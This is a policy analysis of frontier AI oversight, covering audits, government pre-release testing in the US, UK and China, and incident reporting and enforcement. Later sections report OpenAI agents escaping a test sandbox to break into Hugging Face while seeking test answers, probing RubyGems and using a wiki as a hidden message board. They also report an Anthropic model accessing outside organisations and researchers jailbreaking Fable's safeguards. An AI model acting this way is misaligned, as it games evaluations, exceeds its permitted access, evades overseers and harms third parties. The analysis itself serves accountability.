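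Self-assessment does create signed documentation. If the tool turns out to be unfair, the authority knows which company vouched for it and can compare the company's declaration with the evidence.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

New York City already requires bias audits of some hiring software, but Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

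The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its safety commitments.

To keep the audit independent, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. The audit report names everyone who took part and discloses their conflicts of interest.

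The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets and model weights, but an auditor without copies will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterward.

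A developer has a legal duty to follow its own framework, so the audit covers that too. In the earlier example, the auditor could report a material deviation by the developer whose biologists stopped testing early, but give a clean report to the competitor whose framework promised only a quiz.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have had such standards for decades, but no equivalent exists for AI developers' safety practices, so the first auditors will largely have to decide for themselves what a thorough audit involves.

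### California's auditor registry and standards

California legislators removed audit requirements from SB 53 and at least two other AI bills before passing them. Trade groups that opposed another bill, AB 1405, had argued that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and lacked both procedures and rules of professional conduct. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a companion bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

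Governor Newsom has since signed both bills and ordered state agencies to fast-track them. According to the governor's summary, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 covers what they should check. In the version before the committee in July 2026, a seven-member commission would start work by 1 July 2027 and write minimum compliance standards, for checking whether a system meets state law, and advanced safety standards, for checking whether it goes well beyond the law. Only auditors with proven expertise, called independent verification organisations, could assess systems against the advanced standards. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings or hide conflicts of interest.

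Using these standards is voluntary under the July version, and a company isn't liable merely for failing to meet one. California doesn't yet require audits of frontier developers. Illinois does, but it has no AI standards for those audits. The largest developers operate in both states, and auditors working under the Illinois law could adopt California's audit standards if they are ready in time. The proposals Newsom released in November would make independent testing mandatory in California too.

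The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. It preferred established standards bodies, which draw on thousands of specialists. It also asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or, in effect, binding, and whether the public would have the usual right to comment. Europe's experience only partly supports the first objection. JTC 21 has far more experts, but it took years to produce one standard and doesn't disclose their employers. California's commissioners would be public appointees with declared roles, such as representing workers or a large AI business. The committee suggested leaving the technical drafting to specialist working groups.

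### What an auditor can find out

People use "audit" for at least three kinds of check, which need different evidence. The coding assistant's developer could pass one and fail another.

| Question | What the auditor examines | Where the law asks it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the required document exist? | The safety framework and reports | Illinois's audit; any official or member of the public can also check this for published documents |
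| Did the company do what the document promises? | Records, computer logs and interviews with staff | Illinois's audit; a notified body's return visits |
| Is the system safe enough? | The model, its safeguards and the argument for releasing it | The EU Code's outside evaluations; California's voluntary advanced standard |

Ordinary audit methods work well for checking whether a company kept its promises. Suppose a developer's framework requires an executive to approve every change to the biology filters, but 20 of last year's 400 changes had no approval. An auditor who examines 60 changes at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. With a sample of 20 changes, the chance falls to about 65%.

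The same method is poor at finding a single grave breach. If engineers skipped approval only once, on the night before a launch, a sample of 60 would include it 15% of the time. The auditor would do better to pick the riskiest changes and interview the engineers who made them.

Checking a developer's conduct can reveal problems that no test of its model would. For example, an auditor with a list of everyone who used Anthropic's models might have noticed that its bioweapon filters did not cover contractors.

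Judging whether the system is safe enough is harder, because it takes technical skill and a view on how much risk is acceptable. The outside evaluators that the EU Code requires help with the technical part by testing the model and its safeguards. The developer still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Code doesn't ask the evaluators to certify that it is.

Anthropic has proposed giving evaluators a larger role, in a framework that the California committee quotes. A qualified outsider would review each developer's risk report and publish an opinion on its rigour, redactions and overall risk ratings. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report came close to this. A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require licensed organisations to check a developer's compliance and the adequacy of its framework twice a year.

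The public can easily misread a clean safety audit, because few people will know that the auditor checked whether the AI company kept promises it wrote itself. Illinois could reduce this confusion with little added burden by requiring each audit summary to state what the auditor checked.

### Who pays, and who is qualified

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year in profit from the coding assistant's developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A damning report in the first year could cost the firm the remaining $4 million, even though its contract follows Illinois's rule that payment can't depend on the result. The firm would weigh that loss against the damage to its reputation if it approved a company that later caused a disaster, but the disaster may never happen or may come long after the audit.

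Some of the best-known audits of algorithms avoided this problem because nobody hired the auditors. The California committee recalls that in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software for predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes. In 2020, Twitter's users noticed that its photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over black ones, and the company later confirmed it. Outsiders like these choose their own questions and have no client to lose. But they see only what a product does in public, so they can't check a developer's internal approvals or test a model before release.

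Strict independence rules also shrink an already small pool of potential auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI researchers may lack audit experience or be too close to the industry. The EU Code exempts developers from outside evaluation if they can't find a qualified evaluator. This keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also means less outside testing during a shortage.

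Few people will train as auditors if no client has to pay for an audit, which makes it hard to build the profession first, as opponents of mandatory audits want. Anthropic made a similar point in 2024, when it argued that building a trial version was the way to learn what testing should look like. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for binding tests by qualified third parties. Illinois's delay until 2028 is a reasonable compromise, since auditors can count on future customers and have about 18 months to prepare.

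Changing who pays auditors would do more for their independence than another rule about conflicts of interest. Anthropic's proposal includes funding evaluators with government money or a shared fund, so that they don't rely on any one developer. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. If the state also paid auditors from those fees and assigned one to each company, developers would still pay for the audits but could no longer choose their auditors.

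## Government testing and review before release

A government laboratory can test a model directly, without relying on the developer's records or on an auditor the developer pays. The United States, the United Kingdom and China examine some models before the public can use them. The EU relies on the developer's report at that stage, although its AI Office can evaluate models as part of its enforcement powers.

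### The US framework

The United States has had a federal framework for testing the most capable models since August 2026, but the government hasn't published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, lists basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

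The framework comes from *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to design the voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

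The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to those partners, so the public may wait longer. If the coding assistant's developer planned to release the model to hospitals on 1 May and to everyone else on 1 June, officials could start testing on 1 April.

The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review will miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the testing period is too short. The criteria are narrow in that they concern only cyber capabilities, so a model could be very good at helping someone make a pathogen and still not be a covered frontier model.

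The framework also exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). It covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, which in practice probably means those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The exemption matters less while the strongest models are closed, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds. If officials discover a problem after release, a company can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall downloaded weights.

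Outsiders have learned little more through the courts. After the Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the government handed over 132 pages. These revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group.

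### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Federal testing of AI models began before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department agency that developed the AI Risk Management Framework. Anthropic and OpenAI provide access to major new models before and after release under earlier agreements with NIST. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the test results.

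CAISI tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but it doesn't decide whether the model may go on sale. The executive order gives it no formal decision-making role either, since the NSA designates the covered models and the lead agencies only consult NIST's director, along with other officials.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff of the Commerce Department's AI centre to report informally to a White House office. The story calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI's new name. The White House also negotiates with developers over releases, so testers who report to it may find it harder to deliver an inconvenient result.

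### How Anthropic had to withdraw two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the order. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which had the stricter safeguards, was open to the public, while Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

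The letter relied on export control law, under which giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such "is-informed" letters about semiconductor sales to China. This letter applied to every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

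Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal claims in the letter. The department treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and remote access to the model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software. A bill in Congress would give it power over such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

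The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic argued that this gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and the government hasn't published its own analysis. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration maintained that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

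Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear what standard the original safeguards had failed to meet.

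On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, reserving the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. No other agencies had formally reviewed the original decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told a House committee no such review was required.

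### How OpenAI limited GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such advance request to an American AI company. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 companies whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI describes this as a short-term step towards wider access and argues that it shouldn't become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

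### Is this licensing?

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that government review before release now works as a licensing system in practice. The government influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it first, and when the public can use it. No single step amounts to a licence, but the action against Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request. OpenAI had seen that action two weeks before it limited GPT-5.6. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later.

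People with different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, cites an earlier prediction that the order would create an involuntary preapproval system and presents the events of June as confirmation.

The order's wording counts against this reading because it rules out using the order to require licences. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own restrictions as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. A licensing system normally forbids everyone in a field to operate without permission, but Anthropic lawfully released both models on 9 June without permission, and most developers don't fall under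 the framework.

Developers don't need a licence to release a model, but the largest ones have good reason to act as if they did. The June letter is better described as a recall, because the government acted against particular products after they went on sale. Anthropic then needed a licence, but only to give foreign nationals access.

A proper licensing system would protect developers more in some ways, because an applicant would normally know the criteria, get a decision by a deadline, receive reasons for a refusal, and be able to appeal. Even before the withdrawals, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Conner gives an example of how a president could abuse that discretion, by secretly giving only one political party early access to a powerful model before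 an election.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is a research body inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how easily people can defeat their safeguards, and whether models might escape human control. It also studies wider effects on society, such as persuasion.

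Developers voluntarily give AISI access to their models, often before release. This access can be extensive, as in the sandbox tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, where AISI could turn off the unreleased model's safeguards. Even with this access, AISI must deal with models that increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

AISI can't demand access to a model, fine a company or block a release. If it found that the coding assistant could shut down a hospital's network, it would tell the developer, which could add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead anyway. The last outcome is plausible because AISI has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested, and companies keep releasing models.

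AISI has influence because it gives developers expert testing that they might struggle to buy and that they can cite. When Anthropic objected to the June directive, it pointed out that AISI, the US government and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But an institute that relies on developers' goodwill has a weaker version of the conflict of interest that paid auditors face. If it publishes damaging results too readily, a company may give it less time with the next model or a more restricted version of it.

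American policy can also cut off AISI's access to models. As written, the June directive barred AISI's foreign testers from both models unless Anthropic obtained a licence. The unpublished framework could have a similar effect, so Conner's question about foreign governments matters to Britain.

### China's filing system and pass marks

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots, but not models that companies use only internally.

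The company tests its service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials review the documents and test the service themselves before the national office decides. A company that launches without completing this process, called "filing," breaks the rules, and the authorities can order it to suspend the service. This makes China's system much closer to licensing than the American system is.

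The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It is formally a recommended standard, but officials use it to judge filings. It specifies minimum sample sizes and pass marks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People review training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Software reviews training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
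| Answers to questions designed to provoke unsafe content | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Some of the questions the model should answer are about China's political system, history and culture, so it can't avoid those subjects altogether. Anthropic made the same trade-off between blocking dangerous requests and blocking harmless ones with its new classifier, but no published American rule limits how many harmless requests a developer may block.

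The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. One group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The tests serve censorship as well as safety. They mainly check what a chatbot writes, so they reveal little about whether an AI agent could, for example, hack a hospital.

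The pass marks would also be too lenient for the most dangerous requests. Suppose a model refuses exactly 95% of attempts to get forbidden instructions, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tried 20 phrasings of a request would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

Who draws the sample of questions also matters. A model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse has about a 10% chance of passing a single 300-question test by luck. If the company quietly ran the test ten times, each with a fresh sample from a large bank of questions, it would have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. Officials' own tests help to prevent this because the company can't choose which result officials see.

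### Comparing the three systems

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | The NSA and other agencies; CAISI for its own tests | AISI, with access that the developer agrees to | The standard sets the method; the company prepares questions and officials run their own tests |
| Are the criteria public? | No | AISI publishes some methods and results, but sets no pass mark | Yes, including sample sizes and pass marks |
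| What legal effect does a failed test have? | None under the framework, but the Commerce Department may use export controls | None | The company can't complete its filing or lawfully launch the service |
| Can the developer appeal? | The order creates no enforceable rights; a company can challenge an export control directive in court | There is no binding decision to appeal | The Interim Measures have no special appeal procedure, which leaves general administrative law |

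A developer in the United States can face serious legal consequences without knowing what standard it failed to meet. China's criteria are much clearer, though a company there may hesitate to sue the internet regulator. A developer in Britain doesn't need an appeal, but the public has no protection if the developer ignores a bad result.

Secrecy is reasonable for some parts of the American tests. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them. But an agency can keep its tasks secret and still publish its procedure, deadlines and pass marks.

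Anthropic's proposed criteria for rating jailbreaks could serve this purpose. They cover how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion if weaker models really could do the same work. The government could have disputed that claim with its own tests, and outsiders would have known what the disagreement was about.

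A government also needs to be able to act quickly, since criminals could exploit a dangerous model within hours of its release. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such an order could lapse after a fixed period, such as 14 days, unless the government published its reasons. In June, a 14-day limit would have required the Commerce Department to publish its reasons by the day it instead issued a list of approved users.

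## Incident reports, information requests and penalties

Officials who test a model for a few weeks before release will miss some dangers, and many models never go through government testing. Regulators therefore often learn that a risk assessment was mistaken only when something goes wrong. They can then demand documents, order changes or seek penalties, depending on the law.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

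### How regulators find out

OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). In September, independent security researchers reported an earlier case from May, in which OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempt, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

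Developers can only report incidents they know about, so regulators need other sources of information. The EU's AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What developers must report, and when

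In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 added a similar duty in January 2026.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, under which an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to one of these results:

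- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
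- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deadlines vary more than the definitions:

| Rules | Duty begins | Deadline for the first report |
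|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | August 2025 | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring tools | December 2027 | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
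| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, according to Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, so neither New York's law nor Illinois's applied to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Most of these deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, which favours companies that don't look for incidents. Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier examples breaks into a customer's servers on 1 June. A developer with good monitoring notices the next day and must report by 7 June under the Code. A developer with poor monitoring hears about it from the customer on 1 September and has until 6 September. Both can meet the deadline, although the second leaves officials uninformed for three months.

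Incident reporting for high-risk systems is mainly meant to help authorities spot harmful patterns. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report as an early warning system for such patterns and a way to hold providers accountable. If the CV-screening vendor's monitoring showed that its tool had started to rank qualified women too low much more often, the vendor might have to report this as a breach of equality law.

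### Was the break-in reportable in the EU?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. That caution is justified, because the Act's definition of a serious incident and its exemption for research are both open to dispute.

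Nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working, so the duty to report depends on harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. The agents compromised another company's servers, which may count as serious harm to property. The datasets may also have contained personal data, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. HSF Kramer point out that data breach rules apply even if no human carried out the attack. Those rules normally require whoever controls the data to report the breach, which here would probably be Hugging Face. A privacy regulator might therefore hear about an incident that the AI developer has no duty to report.

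The Code of Practice fits the case better because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches also covers cyberattacks involving a model. OpenAI has signed the Code, but signing is voluntary.

The exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market is a bigger obstacle. CEP's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* also links the reporting duty to market access. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the evaluation also included GPT-5.6 Sol (City & State PA, 2026), which OpenAI had begun releasing to selected customers in June. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by the time of the attack and contributed to it, the argument for a duty to report is much stronger.

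The AI Office could also argue from Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Act's exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but applying that exclusion here would be hard to justify because OpenAI had meant to keep the test away from the real world.

Near misses are a clearer gap. If OpenAI had stopped the agents just before they entered Hugging Face's systems, the Act would probably not have required a report, even though the public would have been no safer from the next attempt. The Code partly fills this gap. Near misses can require a developer to reassess its framework or update a model report, though the rules on reporting incidents don't mention them (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

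OpenAI did not file a formal report about RubyGems, and Euractiv suggests the company may interpret "serious" narrowly. Accounts differ on a third case, in which OpenAI agents used a German-language wiki as a makeshift message board. Hennis and The Next Web wrote in September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about it, while Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI hadn't filed one. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has published the filings, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

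### The gap in California's law

A developer lost control of AI agents that then attacked another company. California officials said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law was written to prevent incidents similar to this one, but it counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the damage was far below the $1 billion needed to qualify as a catastrophe.

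The fourth item on California's list comes closest to covering the incident. The agents bypassed controls that OpenAI designed to keep them off the internet. But the incident would be reportable only if they had also deceived OpenAI and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could dispute both points.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested. This wording would have been easier to apply to the break-in because it covered increased danger as well as actual injury.

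SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents is too high for a law that is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks. If officials hear only about incidents that hurt people, they learn little from near misses, which are much more common. A lower threshold would bring in many trivial reports, but California could require short summaries of near misses and full reports only for actual harm.

### Had OpenAI foreseen the danger?

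OpenAI said publicly that it did not foresee the agents acting this way. California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

Both laws required OpenAI to consider the general danger. As a signatory of the EU Code, it had to assess cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 required its safety framework to address models that get around the company's oversight during internal use. But a framework can cover these risks without predicting that agents would attack an outside company to do better on a test.

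A regulator would learn more by asking what OpenAI did with its general knowledge of the danger. If OpenAI assumed in its assessment that the test environment would prevent an escape, officials should ask who checked that assumption and what evidence they had. If OpenAI allowed for an escape, officials should ask why nobody there noticed when one happened. The answers are in internal records, which an incident report may not include.

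### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can obtain such records. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use a series of increasingly forceful powers over general-purpose models, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes in order.

**Information requests.** Article 91 lets the office demand documents such as model reports and technical documentation. For the break-in, it could ask for OpenAI's risk assessment of the evaluation and a list of similar incidents. Providers can face fines for refusing, or for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

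**Evaluation.** If the documents aren't enough, or if the EU's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, Article 92 lets the office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The office can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, and ask for source code. Before that, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. An evaluation could show whether a model tends to break out of test environments, but it would reveal much less about how OpenAI had built and monitored the environment that failed.

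**Orders.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Commitments suit the Hugging Face case better than a withdrawal because an unreleased model is not on the market. A binding commitment to isolate future tests properly would address the problem, if the Act applies to those tests.

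**Fines.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates that it would exceed €9 billion. The same limits apply to ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence of a more serious offence. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these two violations, 1% or €7.5 million, which contradicts Article 101.

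The Commission imposes these fines itself. Under EU privacy law, national authorities impose fines, and critics have called some of these authorities inconsistent and understaffed.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, describes its earlier approach as very cooperative. In its requests, the office assumed that providers had used that earlier period to check whether their models posed systemic risk, prepare their documents and either sign the Code or find another way to comply.

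The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, explained the questions in Euractiv's article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It did not send the questions to some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

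By early October the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about their summer incidents. In Anthropic's case, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The office had judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions go well beyond a single break-in. If OpenAI's answers showed that similar failures had happened before, the company's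 original risk assessment would be harder to defend.

The next step may be a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open one into each company, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission pursues that theory, the case will test how far the research exemption extends.

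The timing could also complicate a fine, because the duty to report serious incidents already applied in July but the Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August. Misleading answers to the autumn requests would be a much simpler basis for a penalty.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only some of them supervise the most capable models, and Christoph calls the responsible unit small. The non-profit Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

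Officials need many more staff to check the answers to a questionnaire than to send it. A reviewer might have to compare a developer's account with thousands of pages of agent logs, then rerun the tests the developer cites. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work, but Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most capable models.

The Digital Omnibus has increased the office's workload by giving it more responsibility for AI systems, particularly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission has drafted procedures for these cases. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute supports the procedures overall but asks for stronger protection for third parties who provide information. An understaffed regulator has particular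 reason to protect these people because their information can help it decide what to investigate.

### California's lawsuit

The maximum penalties in California and New York are small for the large developers they cover. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. They apply to large developers that fail to report a critical safety incident, publish a required document or follow their own framework. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Hochul's announcement.

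The break-in didn't trigger SB 53's reporting duty, but California could still use other laws. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that called on OpenAI to be more transparent, City & State PA reported. California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

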